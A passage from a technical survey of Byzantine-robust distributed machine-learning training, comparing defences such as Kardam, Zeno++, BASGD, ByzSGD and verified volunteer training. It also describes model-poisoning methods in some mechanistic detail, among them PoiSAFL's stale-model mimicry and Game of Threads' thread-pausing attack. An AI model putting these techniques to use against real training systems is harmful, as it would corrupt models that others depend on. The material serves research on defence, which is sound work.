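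Nodes that send updates more often also have more influence on the model. Suppose that two of ten nodes are malicious and each sends updates ten times as often as an honest node. For every 8 honest updates the server receives 20 malicious ones, so a fifth of the nodes supply 71% of the updates. The attackers don't need faster hardware, since they can skip computing a real gradient. Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, therefore measure the threat by the Byzantine share of updates instead of the share of nodes.

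Damaskinos and colleagues prove that some restriction is necessary. If honest nodes can be arbitrarily late and the server accepts any number of consecutive gradients from one node, a single Byzantine node can supply every update and steer the model arbitrarily.

### Kardam's two filters

Kardam, by Damaskinos and colleagues, was the first defence for asynchronous training with Byzantine nodes. Its Lipschitz filter checks whether gradients change at a plausible rate as the model moves. When a gradient g arrives, the server computes

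‖g − g′‖ / ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖,

where g′ is the gradient it applied in the previous step. Each node also has a ratio of its own, based on its last two gradients and the copies it used for them. The server ranks these ratios and accepts g only if its ratio is no higher than the (n − f)-th smallest.

In the running example, the last step used a gradient of 2.5 to move the model from 2.5 to 1.25. A fresh honest gradient of 1.25 has a ratio of 1. An attacker who reverses that gradient and multiplies it by ten sends −12.5, which has a ratio of 12. A limit slightly above 1 rejects the attacker's gradient, but it also rejects the slow node's honest gradient of 10, which has a ratio of 6.

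The frequency filter limits the influence of fast nodes. The server keeps a list of the nodes that sent the last 2f accepted gradients. It rejects a new gradient if accepting it would mean that any f nodes had sent more than f of the latest 2f + 1 accepted gradients. At least f + 1 of those 2f + 1 gradients therefore come from honest nodes.

This rule in effect requires all 2f + 1 gradients in the list to come from different nodes. If one node appeared twice, that node and any f − 1 others would account for f + 1 gradients. With ten nodes and f = 3, a node whose gradient the server has just accepted must wait for six others before it can contribute again. If the three Byzantine nodes send nothing, the seven honest ones have to take turns in a fixed order, at the pace of the slowest. Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may be too harsh and can force nodes into a shuffled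 rotation.

Kardam's guarantee requires n > 3f + 1, verified sender identities, and honest nodes that draw on the same data distribution. Byzantine nodes can also waste honest work by sending gradients that barely change. The low ratios of these gradients lower the limit, and the server may then reject the gradients of up to f honest nodes. With ten nodes and f = 3, that could leave four of the seven honest nodes contributing.

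In the main attack test in 2018, three of ten nodes, one more than the theorem allows, sent the reversed gradient multiplied by ten, and Kardam rejected all of their gradients. A filter that rejects everything would also pass this test, and later experiments suggest that Kardam came close to doing so. Xie and colleagues found that it rejected nearly 99% of honest gradients under the same attack, though they used four and eight Byzantine nodes out of ten, well beyond Kardam's limit. Yang and Li (2020), in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, found the problem with only three Byzantine nodes. Kardam rejected about the same proportion of honest gradients as of Byzantine ones, and training failed whatever number of Byzantine nodes they configured it for.

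### Clean data at the server

A server with its own clean data can judge each gradient by itself. In Zeno++, by Xie and colleagues, it proceeds as follows:

1. The server computes a reference gradient v on a random batch of clean data, and renews it after every few updates.
2. When a gradient arrives, the server rescales it to the length of v. Call the result g.
3. The server applies g only if γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε.

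The inner product ⟨v, g⟩ is large when the two gradients point the same way, so the first term estimates how much the step would lower the loss on the clean data. The constant ρ penalises long steps, and ε sets how much apparent harm the server accepts.

Rescaling makes the method tolerant of slow nodes. In the running example v is 1.25, so the server shortens the late gradient from 10 to 1.25 and the model moves safely to 0.625. After rescaling, g and v have the same length, so the test depends only on that length and the angle between them. With the settings in the experiments (γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002 and ε = 0.1) and a reference gradient of length 1, the server accepts any angle up to about 95 degrees. If the reference gradient is shorter than about 0.31, the server accepts even an exactly reversed gradient, though the resulting step is short.

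Zeno++ needs no sender identities, and its convergence theorem sets no limit on the staleness of updates or the number of Byzantine nodes. But the clean data must resemble the nodes' training data. The theorem also counts only accepted updates, so it doesn't limit how long training takes when most messages are false.

Xie and colleagues tested Zeno++ on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 clean images at the server and 47,500 images spread over ten nodes. With four Byzantine nodes sending reversed gradients, training was only slightly slower than without an attack. With eight, it was much slower but still better than training on the clean images alone, while Kardam and undefended training failed. The drawback was that the server rejected about half of the honest gradients.

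AFLGuard, which Fang and colleagues proposed in 2022, also uses clean data. The server trains on that data to produce a reference update and rejects arriving updates that differ too much from it. This comparison doesn't rely on an honest majority either. Pang, Zhao and colleagues tested three older attacks against AFLGuard in *PoiSAFL* (2025) and found that they did little damage even when 40% of the nodes were malicious.

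### Collecting updates in buffers

BASGD, by Yang and Li, needs no clean data. The server assigns every node to one of B buffers and averages the gradients that arrive in each. Once every buffer contains at least one gradient, the server combines the B averages with a robust rule such as the median, updates the model and empties the buffers.

A node can affect only its own buffer, however often it sends. With five buffers of two nodes each, the two fast attackers from the earlier example can spoil at most two of the five averages, so a median still works. In general, the median needs more than 2f buffers. With as many buffers as nodes, BASGD could tolerate nearly half the nodes being Byzantine, but the server would have to wait for every node at every step, as in synchronous training. Fewer buffers make training faster but less robust. Unless the server reassigns nodes, a buffer whose members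 are all Byzantine can halt training if none of them sends anything.

Yang and Li compared BASGD with Kardam on image classification, with three and then six Byzantine nodes that sent either reversed gradients or random disturbances. BASGD was much more accurate in both cases. According to the survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022), BASGD has the same theoretical convergence rate as ordinary asynchronous SGD. Dahan and Levy object that its guarantee, like those of Kardam, Zeno++ and AFLGuard, leaves an error that more honest data doesn't remove. These claims are compatible because two methods can converge at the same rate to different final errors.

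### Weighting nodes by their number of updates

In Dahan and Levy's method, the server keeps the latest vector from every node and weights it by the number of updates that node has sent. Each time a new vector arrives, the server applies a weighted robust rule, such as a weighted median. Suppose two honest nodes have sent 40 updates each and hold 1 and 1.2, while three Byzantine nodes have sent five each and hold −10. The ordinary median is −10, but the weighted median is 1 because the Byzantine nodes sent only 15 of the 95 updates.

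The weights reflect how reliable each vector is. Honest nodes send a corrected form of momentum,

dₛ = g(x) + (1 − 1/s)(dₛ₋₁ − g(x′)),

where s counts the node's updates, x is its current copy of the model and x′ its previous one. The node computes both gradients on the same batch, so their difference shows how the gradient has changed as the model moved, and the node can bring its old momentum up to date. The proven bound on the squared error of dₛ shrinks as 1/s, which makes a node with 40 updates much more reliable than one with five.

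The server can use more of the honest vectors than a median does by averaging the vectors closest to the weighted median. It keeps enough of them to make up a share 1 − λ of the total weight, where λ is the assumed Byzantine share of updates. When λ is 0, this is the plain weighted average. The constants in the proof are large, though, so the bound for this rule is better than the one for the weighted median only when λ is below about 1%.

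The guarantee holds as long as Byzantine nodes have supplied less than half of all updates at every point in training. Read literally, this condition requires the first two updates to be honest. The remaining error then falls towards zero in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates, and the bound doesn't grow with the number of parameters. Dahan and Levy were the first to prove this for asynchronous training with Byzantine nodes. But the theorem covers only convex (bowl-shaped) losses, nodes with identically distributed data, and delays that don't depend on the data. If the nodes' data weren't identically distributed, the error floor from heterogeneity would return.

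Weighting by updates also gives attackers more influence if they send updates faster. The two fast nodes among ten would hold 71% of the weight and control the weighted median, whereas an ordinary median of each node's latest vector would give them 20% of the weight. The method therefore suits networks where something else, such as a cap on each node's sending rate, limits the Byzantine share of updates.

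| Defence | What the server needs | Byzantine share tolerated | Effect of two fast attackers among ten nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kardam with f = 2 | Verified identities | Less than a third of nodes | At most 2 of any 5 accepted updates in a row |
| Zeno++ | Clean data | Any share of nodes | Any number of updates, if they pass the test |
| BASGD with five buffers and a median | Verified identities | Nodes in fewer than half of the buffers | At most 2 of the 5 averages |
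| Weighted median | Verified identities | Less than half of updates | 71% of the weight, so the guarantee fails |

The experiments tested a setting where weighting should help. On CIFAR-10, eight of 17 nodes were Byzantine but supplied only 30% or 40% of the updates, and the weighted rules were more accurate than the unweighted ones. The corrected momentum that the proof relies on did no better than ordinary momentum, although both did better than plain gradients.

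### Hiding among slow nodes

Many systems now use a compromise called semi-asynchronous training, in which the server collects updates for a fixed interval and then aggregates them. This gives it a batch to compare, but the batch contains updates from models of different ages. PoiSAFL, the attack by Pang and colleagues, exploits the variation that the server must tolerate:

1. The attacker trains a "seed" model to misclassify as many examples as possible.
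2. It trains a malicious model for each node it controls, partly to imitate the seed model and partly to give correct answers. It stops when the model's loss is at most 2.5 times that of an honest model as old as the oldest the server accepts.
3. It scales the parameters until the malicious model is closer to the current global model than that old honest model is. If this fails, it returns to step 2.

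The malicious models resemble late ones, but the attacker sends them as promptly as the fastest honest nodes do. In the experiments, the attacker controlled 12 of 60 nodes, and honest nodes took between one and six intervals to produce an update. The 48 honest nodes therefore supplied about 19 updates per interval, and the malicious nodes supplied 12, or 39% of the total. If the server simply averaged the updates, with weights inversely proportional to staleness, the malicious nodes would have about half of the total weight, so damping would strengthen the attack.

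The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on Fashion-MNIST with identically distributed data. Accuracy without an attack was 89–90%, so a loss of 79 points brings it down to about the level of random guessing. In the last column, the attacker knew which defence the server used and skipped the steps of the attack that weren't needed against it.

| Defence | Strongest of six older attacks | PoiSAFL | PoiSAFL, defence known |
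|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 7.1 | 58.8 | 79.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.8 | 36.2 | 79.5 |
| AFLGuard | 0.2 | 17.6 | 38.4 |
| LFR (rejects models that raise the loss on clean data) | 0.6 | 47.8 | 79.5 |
| Efilter (rejects models that make uncertain predictions) | 4.9 | 48.4 | 79.6 |

AFLGuard held up best, but it still lost far more accuracy than its results against the older attacks would suggest. The comparison overstates how much better the malicious models are, because nodes running the older attacks sent updates at their own, often slow, pace. Pang and colleagues give this as one reason the older attacks did so little damage. A fairer test would let every attack send updates equally fast. The new attack also did more damage as the server accepted older updates, which supports the idea that tolerance for slow nodes hides the attack.

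### Attacks through timing alone

An attacker can also poison a model without sending false gradients. *Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020) studies training on one rented machine, where many threads (parallel strands of a program) update a shared model without waiting for one another. A trusted execution environment protects the program's data and code, but the machine owner's operating system still decides when each thread runs.

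Their simplest attack exploits the fact that step lengths usually shrink during training. In their setup, the step length fell from 0.1 to 0.001. The attacker pauses a thread early on, while its step length is still 0.1, and resumes it near the end. The thread then takes a step 100 times too long, which can move the model far from its solution. Damping by staleness wouldn't prevent this if the thread reads the current model after it resumes, because its gradient would be fresh and only its step length would be out of date.

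The attacker can also push the model towards a chosen class by pausing a thread that has drawn a batch with unusually many examples of that class. With ten equally common classes, each fills 10% of a batch on average. But over 200 passes through CIFAR-10 with batches of 64, the researchers expected one or two batches in which a given class filled at least 30%. An attacker can spot these batches from the program's memory accesses, or predict them if the random seed is public. Using two such batches, the researchers raised the share of test images that a ResNet-18 assigned to the target class from about 10% to between 26% and 37%, depending on the class.

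A third version of the attack works without the outdated step length. Many threads compute gradients from the same copy of the model, using batches skewed towards one class, and then apply them one after another. The steps are short but point in similar directions, so they add up. This took far more threads, up to 1,000 in the experiments with less skewed batches.

All three versions of the attack have to happen just before training ends, because the model otherwise recovers. The researchers used a program that imitated training to show that an operating system can pause the right threads on a protected processor. They measured the damage separately, by making the malicious updates directly in ordinary training code.

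If a server sets the step length, a paused thread can't keep an old one. Making the threads wait for one another after each pass through the data also helps. Neither measure stops the version of the attack that uses many threads, and a limit on staleness would have to be tuned carefully to stop it. Byzantine defences offer little protection because they assume that only some nodes misbehave, while an operating system can delay all of them. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues add that peer-to-peer training is vulnerable to the attacks on step length, although they didn't test this.

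### Asynchronous training without a server

The guarantees for Kardam, Zeno++, BASGD and the weighted rules depend on one server that sees every update. The asynchronous results that hold without a server cover averaging agreement and related methods on complete networks, and the version of gossip by Gaucher and colleagues that lets a node proceed when a few neighbours are late. These methods wait for a minimum number or weight of messages, so an attacker cannot gain extra influence by sending messages faster.

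Each gossiping node could run one of the server's filters on its own neighbours, but the filter's conditions would then have to hold in every neighbourhood. Kardam's filter would need more than 3b + 1 senders at each node to allow for b Byzantine neighbours, which rules out most sparse networks. With Zeno++, a node would have to use its own data as the clean reference, so it would reject honest neighbours whose data differ, as UBAR does. Even a fresh gradient would be computed on the sender's model rather than the receiver's, because each node has its own model.

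An attacker's speed can matter even more in fully asynchronous gossip. *FedBGS* (2026) describes the general form, which has no rounds and lets each node decide when to aggregate according to its own policy. In a common version, two nodes that make contact both move to the average of their values. If an attacker contacts the same node ten times in a row and always sends z, the node's original value makes up only 1/1,024 of the resulting average, and z makes up the rest. A node can prevent this by counting each neighbour at most once between its own training steps, or by deciding itself when to fetch a neighbour's model.

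*Fast and Efficient Asynchronous Gossip Algorithm* (2026) replaces the average with a median in asynchronous gossip, and the memory each node needs doesn't grow with its number of neighbours. The median protects against bad data in nodes that follow the protocol, but a Byzantine node can still send false messages while the others compute it.

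## When the parameter servers may be malicious too

A Byzantine server makes filters on incoming updates useless, because it can ignore the workers' gradients and send out any model. Some designs therefore replace the single trusted server with several, each holding its own copy of the model, and tolerate a minority of Byzantine servers. This could suit a bank or hospital group that wants to train across its branches without letting one hacked machine control the result. Below, n is the number of workers and f is the number of Byzantine workers, while nₛ and fₛ are the same counts for servers.

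### The cost of keeping servers identical

The standard way to replicate a server is state machine replication. All replicas start in the same state and agree on the order in which to process incoming messages, so the honest replicas stay identical. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, point out that this takes several rounds of large messages per training step and requires different workers to compute on the same batch of data, which is a problem if the data are private.

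El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*, argue that training doesn't need this much agreement. Honest servers can hold slightly different models as long as every model ends up accurate.

However, the differences grow if the servers never compare models. Suppose three honest workers send the gradients 1, 2 and 3 to servers A and B, while a Byzantine worker sends 1 to A and 3 to B. Both servers use minimum-diameter averaging, which here averages the three closest values. A averages 1, 1 and 2 to get 1.33, while B averages 2, 3 and 3 to get 2.67. With a step length of 0.1, their models move 0.13 further apart, and the attacker can repeat this at every step. In an asynchronous network, the models can drift apart even without an attack, because each server may proceed with gradients from a different set of workers.

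### ByzSGD step by step

GuanYu, an earlier algorithm from the same group, has the servers compare models at every training step. This adds a third exchange to the usual two, and the proof has to assume a limit on how far apart honest servers' models can be. Its successor, ByzSGD, makes the extra exchange only once every T steps. All honest servers start from the same model, and training then proceeds as follows:

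1. Every server sends its model to every worker. Each worker waits for the first q models and takes their coordinate-wise median.
2. The worker computes a gradient at this median model and sends it to every server.
3. Each server waits for a set number of gradients, combines them by minimum-diameter averaging, and updates its own model.
4. After every T steps, the servers also send their models to one another, and each replaces its own with the median of the first q models.

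To choose T, El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate how fast the servers drift apart. The combined gradients of two honest servers differ by at most three times the largest distance between honest gradients. Let l limit how fast gradients change as the model moves, and let K be the largest distance allowed between honest models. Each step of length γ then adds at most 3γlK to the distance between two servers, so T must be at most 1/(3γl). For example, if γl is 0.001, the servers can go 333 steps without comparing models, the interval used in the paper's experiments. The estimate is a guide rather than a strict limit because it leaves out the noise from random batches, which caused all of the drift in the example above.

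The asynchronous version requires nₛ ≥ 3fₛ + 2 and n ≥ 3f + 1. It needs one more server than the usual 3fₛ + 1 because q must be at least 2fₛ + 2. With only 2fₛ + 1 models, a median could fall on the most extreme honest value, and the extra honest model prevents this.

### How medians pull the servers together

The proof treats each parameter separately and measures its range across the honest servers. A majority of the q values that a server collects come from honest servers, so the median of all q always lies within the honest range. Byzantine servers therefore can't widen the range, whatever they send.

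Whether the range shrinks depends on whose messages arrive first. Suppose four honest servers hold 0, four hold 8, and a ninth server is Byzantine. Each honest server takes the median of four values, including its own. If every honest server hears from two other servers holding 0 and from the Byzantine one, the servers at 0 stay at 0. A server at 8 has 8, 0, 0 and a false value, so its median is at most 4, and the range shrinks by at least half. For other starting values, the proof guarantees that some pattern of arrivals cuts the range to three quarters or less of its original size.

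El-Mhamdi and colleagues then assume that every possible pattern of arrivals has probability at least ρ > 0. Each exchange therefore multiplies the expected range by at most 1 − ρ/4. New gradients push the servers apart again, but by an amount proportional to the step length. As the steps shrink towards zero, the contraction from the medians outweighs this spread and the honest models converge.

The theorem guarantees only extremely slow convergence. With nine servers, eight of them honest, each honest server can receive messages from any two or three of the other seven honest ones. That gives 56 possibilities per server and about 97 trillion patterns across all eight, so the rarest pattern has a probability of at most about 1 in 97 trillion. Real convergence should be much faster because many patterns shrink the range, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't account for them.

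The 2020 version of the proof has two further weaknesses. First, one step requires q to be at most half the number of honest servers. Since q is at least 2fₛ + 2, the proof needs at least 5fₛ + 4 servers, which is nine for one Byzantine server instead of the stated five. Second, the theorem concludes that the gradient at every honest server's model tends to zero, but one of its assumptions keeps that gradient above a lower bound that grows with the number of parameters and with 1/ρ. The proof therefore applies to training only until the gradient reaches that bound.

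### When the network chooses the pattern

The assumption about arrivals is questionable because an attacker may influence which messages arrive late. In the nine-server example, suppose each server receives messages only from two servers on its own side and from the Byzantine server. A server at 8 then has three 8s, including its own, and one false value, so it stays at 8. The servers at 0 likewise stay at 0. An attacker that can delay messages between the two groups can repeat this pattern in every exchange.

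In their later work on averaging agreement, El-Mhamdi and colleagues criticised this assumption and dropped it, along with ByzSGD's assumption of identically distributed data. They describe networks without servers, but they say their method adapts easily to separate servers and workers.

### Checking one model instead of collecting many

In a synchronous network, workers can avoid fetching a model from every server. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis introduced this idea in an algorithm called LiuBei, and ByzSGD's synchronous version adopts it. A worker asks one server for its model, taking the servers in turn, and applies two tests:

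- **The Lipschitz filter** adapts Kardam's test for gradients to models. The worker predicts the next model from its own last gradient. It then divides the change in its gradient by the distance between its old model and the predicted one, and rejects the server's model if this ratio is high compared with earlier ones.
- **The outliers filter** rejects a model that is too far from the worker's prediction. The limit grows with the number of steps since the servers last compared models.

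The worker uses both tests because a Byzantine server could craft a distant model whose gradient looks normal, or a nearby model that moves training in the wrong direction. If a model fails either test, the worker asks the next server.

In tests with four servers, one of them Byzantine, the filters rejected fewer than 1% of honest models when nobody attacked. When the Byzantine server reversed its model, wasted transfers rose but stayed below 25%. The synchronous version also tolerates more Byzantine workers, since it needs only n ≥ 2f + 1.

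### Measured costs

El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested ByzSGD with up to 20 workers and six servers. On CIFAR-10, with a small image classifier and no attack, its final accuracy was about 5% lower than that of ordinary TensorFlow, a standard training framework. In one comparison, TensorFlow reached 60% accuracy in 268 seconds, and the slowest version of ByzSGD took about 32% longer. Across several models, ByzSGD's overhead in updates per second was 24–176% for the synchronous version and 28–220% for the asynchronous one.

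Training also reached high accuracy when one server reversed its model, sent random numbers, set a tenth of the parameters to zero, or multiplied every parameter by 1.035. Byzantine workers did more damage. When eight of 20 workers used the "a little is enough" attack, accuracy fell from 67% to about 40%. The batches in that test were too small to keep gradient noise within the theorem's limit, and larger batches made training more robust.

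Comparing models more often made training slower but steadier. Under the reversed-model attack, exchanging models at every step gave the smoothest learning curve, while longer intervals made the curve fluctuate more near the end.

In *Garfield*, Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues (2020) compared several designs using one software library. The table shows each design's overhead relative to ordinary, unprotected training. The ranges cover different models, and no node misbehaved during these speed tests.

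| Design | Overhead on ordinary processors | Overhead on graphics processors |
|---|---|---|
| One trusted server, Byzantine workers | 69–492% | 5–219% |
| Several servers that may crash but never lie | 83–537% | 7–286% |
| Several servers, Byzantine servers and workers | 88–544% | 14–292% |
| No servers | 161–1,135% | 24–429% |

Protecting against malicious servers slows training only slightly more than protecting against crashes, so an organisation that already replicates its servers would lose little extra speed, though it may lose accuracy. When Guerraoui and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the Byzantine-robust designs lost up to 10% in final accuracy, while the crash-tolerant design lost nothing. The largest loss occurred when training ran without servers on an asynchronous network.

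Communication accounted for more than 75% of the overhead and robust aggregation for less than 11%. A faster aggregation rule would therefore help much less than sending fewer or smaller messages.

The GPU tests used only three servers to tolerate one Byzantine server. Averaging agreement requires fewer than a third of the servers to be Byzantine, so the honest servers were not guaranteed to converge. The CPU tests used six servers, enough to meet ByzSGD's stated requirement.

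### Committees and ledgers as the aggregator

Many newer designs return to exact agreement but use it less often. In federated learning, clients often train for many steps before sending an update, so the servers need to agree only once per round, on one combined model. A committee of servers votes on that model and records it in a blockchain, a shared ledger in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before. The votes are small, but every member that checks the model still has to receive it.

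*LiFeChain* (2025), a system for connected devices, shows how such a vote works:

1. A primary server shortens any client model that exceeds a set length, scores the models and averages those with the highest scores.
2. It sends a record of the result to the other servers, which check it and vote.
3. A server that has received votes from more than two thirds of the servers sends a commit message to the primary.
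4. Once more than two thirds have committed, the primary adds the record to the ledger and returns the new model to the clients.

*LiteChain* (2025) uses a similar vote for large edge networks, where servers sit close to the devices they serve. Committee members verify the signature, test the quality of the combined model, and check that its identifier is new, so that nobody can resubmit an old model. *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (2025) adds similar quality checks to practical Byzantine fault tolerance, a widely used agreement protocol from 1999. It also requires the leader to show that an update came from real training.

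These protocols keep the usual one-third limit on Byzantine members. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) describes a committee of seven that tolerates two Byzantine members and recommends 20 to 100 members for real use. It estimates ledger fees at about $0.001 per round for 10,000 contributors, excluding the cost of sending and storing models. The paper lists attackers who craft updates to pass its safety filters as only partly covered.

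A vote ensures that honest servers record the same model, but the quality of that model depends on what the servers check before they vote. A dishonest leader could leave out the updates of a few honest hospitals and still produce a model that scores well on the other hospitals' data. To detect this, the other servers would have to receive the individual updates and repeat the aggregation, which would bring back much of the traffic that the vote saved.

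*Enhancing Split Learning with Sharded and Blockchain-Enabled SplitFed Approaches* (2025) has committee members score one another's models. Each member acts as the server for one group of clients and tests the other members' models on its own data. A model's final score is the median of the scores it receives, and the system averages the K best models. Members can't serve on the committee twice in a row, which makes collusion harder.

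An honest majority on the committee isn't enough for the median to protect this vote, because members don't score themselves. Suppose two of five members collude, honest models have a loss of 0.4 and the colluders' models have a loss of 2. An honest member receives two true scores of 0.4 and two false scores of 100, with a median of 50.2. A colluder receives three true scores of 2 and one false score of 0, with a median of 2. The two bad models therefore rank first. The committee needs at least six members to tolerate two colluders, because each honest model must get more true scores than false ones.

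Two-server designs such as *DSFL* (2025) use secure aggregation, which combines updates without revealing individual ones. This protects individual updates from a curious server. But if the two servers report different results, neither can outvote the other, so a client needs other evidence to tell which one is wrong.

### Fewer messages, more concentrated trust

Keeping servers saves traffic because workers don't have to contact one another. The table compares the designs for 20 workers and five servers, or for 20 nodes without servers. It counts each transfer of a model or gradient and leaves out ByzSGD's occasional exchange among servers.

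| Design | Transfers per training step | Byzantine machines tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| One trusted server | 40 | 9 of 20 workers |
| ByzSGD, synchronous | 120 if no model fails the tests | 9 of 20 workers and 1 of 5 servers |
| ByzSGD, asynchronous | 200 | 6 of 20 workers and 1 of 5 servers |
| No servers, minimum-diameter averaging | 380 in each of several exchanges | 3 of 20 nodes |

The difference grows with the number of workers, and Guerraoui and colleagues measured quadratic growth in communication time for their peer-to-peer design. The advantage of keeping servers shrinks if asynchronous ByzSGD uses the nine servers its proof requires, because each step then takes 360 transfers, almost as many as one exchange among 20 peers.

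The separate limits for servers and workers also make the servers valuable targets. Asynchronous ByzSGD can survive seven Byzantine machines out of 25 if six are workers and one is a server, but it can fail with two if both are servers. A worker that waits for four models might receive 0.9 and 1 from honest servers and 100 from each of the two Byzantine ones. The median is then 50.5, and the attackers can move it as far as they like by changing the values they send. In a network of 20 nodes without servers, minimum-diameter averaging tolerates any three Byzantine nodes, and the slower trimmed mean with reliable broadcast tolerates any six.

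Extra servers add little protection if one company runs them all, since a dishonest employee or a flaw in shared software could affect every copy at once. The limit fₛ must therefore cover all the servers of any one operator. If three operators split the servers, at least one runs a third or more of them, which is too many. To survive the loss of any one operator, ByzSGD's stated threshold requires five operators with one server each, or four with at least two each. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that no machine can create false identities, but authenticating each machine doesn't reveal whether several belong to the same owner.

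## Data-parallel training among volunteers on the internet

In data-parallel training among volunteers, hundreds of people may each contribute one machine, which trains a full copy of the same model on its own batches of public data. The volunteers have home internet connections, switch their machines off when they like, and mostly don't know one another.

### Averaging in slices and groups

All-reduce lets nodes compute a shared average without a server. Suppose 16 nodes each hold a 68-megabyte gradient for ALBERT-large, a language model with about 17 million parameters. If every node sent its gradient to all the others, each would upload about a gigabyte per step. In butterfly all-reduce, each node instead cuts its gradient into 16 slices and sends one to each node. The first node averages all 16 versions of slice 1 and returns the result to everyone, the second does the same for slice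 2, and so on. Each node uploads about 128 megabytes in total per step, and this figure hardly grows as more nodes join.

The exchange fails if anyone drops out midway. If each of 300 volunteers has a 1% chance of failing in a given round, all 300 finish only about 5% of the time. *Moshpit SGD* (Ryabinin, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2021) therefore averages within small groups that change from round to round, so a failure disrupts only one group. If 16 nodes form a four-by-four grid, averaging within the rows and then within the columns gives every node the exact average of all 16. The method trained an image classifier 1.3 times faster than competing gossip methods.

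Both techniques also help an attacker. A node that returns a false average for its slice controls that part of every node's model, because no other node averages the same slice. In the grid, a false value that enters one row's average reaches every node in the next round, since each column contains a member of that row.

### Forty volunteers and a Bengali language model

In *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations*, Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) used Hivemind, a software library for decentralized averaging, to build a training system for volunteers. Each device computes gradients at its own pace until the group has processed a fixed number of examples. The devices then average their gradients and take one step, so the result is equivalent to ordinary large-batch training regardless of which devices are online. Devices with fast connections average larger slices of the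 gradient, and a device that misses a step downloads the current model from another.

Thirty Bengali-speaking volunteers and ten others used the system to train sahajBERT, a version of ALBERT-large for Bengali. They contributed 91 devices, of which 15 to 35 were usually active at once, and the researchers added 16 cloud machines. Training took eight days and was 1.8 times as fast as training on eight data-centre graphics processors. The model classified Bengali news with 92.0% accuracy, compared with 90.1% for XLM-R, a multilingual model with 560 million parameters, but scored about one point lower than XLM-R at recognising names.

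The protection against malicious volunteers was an allowlist, so only approved people could join. That is manageable for 40 people, but it limits how far a project can grow.

### Committing to a gradient before the draw

Several of the same researchers then designed a protocol that doesn't require trust in any particular node. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021) assume that fewer than half the nodes are Byzantine and that everyone can access all the training data. A public random seed determines each node's batch, so any node can recompute any other's gradient. One training step works as follows:

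1. Each node computes its gradient, cuts it into n slices and broadcasts a hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint of the data, so the node can't swap in a different gradient later.
2. It sends slice j to node j, which checks the slice against its hash.
3. Node j combines the n versions of its slice by centered clipping, broadcasts a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.
4. The nodes draw a random number together. Each broadcasts a hash of a secret random string, and they reveal the strings only after all the hashes have arrived. Combining the strings gives a number that nobody could predict or choose, and the others ban any node that refuses to reveal its string.
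5. The random number selects m validators and a target for each. A validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of computing one of its own for the next step.

Attackers must therefore commit to a false gradient before they know whether anyone will check it.

The random number also helps to catch nodes that return false averages. Here centered clipping looks for the point v at which the clipped differences cancel out:

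Σᵢ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖) = 0,

where gᵢ is node i's version of the slice and τ is the clipping radius. For the values 0, 1, 2 and 100 and a radius of 3, v is 2, because the clipped differences are −2, −1, 0 and 3. If the node responsible for the slice reports 5 instead, the clipped differences are −3, −3, −3 and 3, which add up to −6.

Other nodes can't check this sum directly because they don't have all the slices. The random number fixes a direction, and each node broadcasts how far its clipped difference points in that direction. These numbers must add up to zero. An accomplice could misreport its number to hide the false average, but a validator who recomputed the accomplice's gradient would notice. The checks add on the order of n² numbers to each node's traffic, or a few hundred for 16 nodes, regardless of the model's size.

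When a validator accuses a node, everyone recomputes the disputed gradient and bans either the validator or the node, whichever was wrong. If only one node can see a violation, such as a slice that never arrives, that node can remove the offender without proof but must leave as well. Attackers who abuse this rule therefore lose one of their own for every honest node they remove. If seven of 16 nodes are Byzantine, one such removal leaves six of 14, a slightly smaller share.

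### Why rare checks are enough

Suppose seven of 16 nodes are Byzantine and there is one validator per step. The validator checks a given attacker with probability 1/16 and is honest with probability 9/16, so the attacker's chance of getting caught in any one step is only about 3.5%. But its chance of surviving falls with every false gradient:

| False gradients sent | Chance that the attacker is still in the run |
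|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% |
| 20 | 49% |
| 50 | 17% |
| 100 | 2.8% |
| 150 | 0.5% |

An attacker sends 28 false gradients on average before it is banned. Attacking only once every ten steps spreads them over about 280 steps but doesn't increase their number. If all seven attackers attack at every step, the bans come faster as the share of honest participants grows, and the last attacker is banned after about 40 steps on average, less than 0.2% of a 25,000-step run.

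Clipping limits the damage in the meantime. Gorbunov and colleagues show that f attackers sending false gradients can together shift a clipped average by at most τf/n per step. Rare checks would be much less useful with plain averaging, because a single false gradient could destroy the model. The argument also depends on enough training remaining for the model to recover, so an attack in the last few steps could still leave it damaged.

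The convergence theorem shows what bans add to robust aggregation. Leaving out constants, the number of steps that brings the gradient's length down to ε is on the order of

1/ε² + σ²/(nε⁴) + n²δσ²/(mε²),

where σ² is the gradient noise and δ is the initial Byzantine fraction. Only the last term comes from the attackers. Halving ε multiplies it by 4, but multiplies the noise term before it by 16, so attackers add almost nothing to the cost of a very accurate solution. For centered clipping with a trusted server but no bans, the corresponding term is δσ²/ε⁴, which is always f times the noise term. The better result depends on shared data, because a validator can't recompute a gradient from private records.

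### Tests with almost half the nodes Byzantine

In the image experiments, 16 nodes trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and seven of them attacked from step 1,000 until they were banned. The attacks included reversed gradients and large random vectors, both scaled up 1,000 times, as well as wrong labels, gradients delayed by 1,000 steps, and the "fall of empires" and "a little is enough" attacks. Byzantine validators never accused anyone.

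With strong clipping, one validator per step was enough against every attack except "a little is enough", which required two. The honest nodes usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps, which fits the calculation above. Without an attack, strong clipping lowered the final accuracy by 0.6%. Centered clipping and two kinds of median, each with a trusted server, failed against most of the attacks. However, those methods could not ban anyone, so the attackers could continue until the end of training.

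The language experiments used ALBERT-large on text from Wikipedia:

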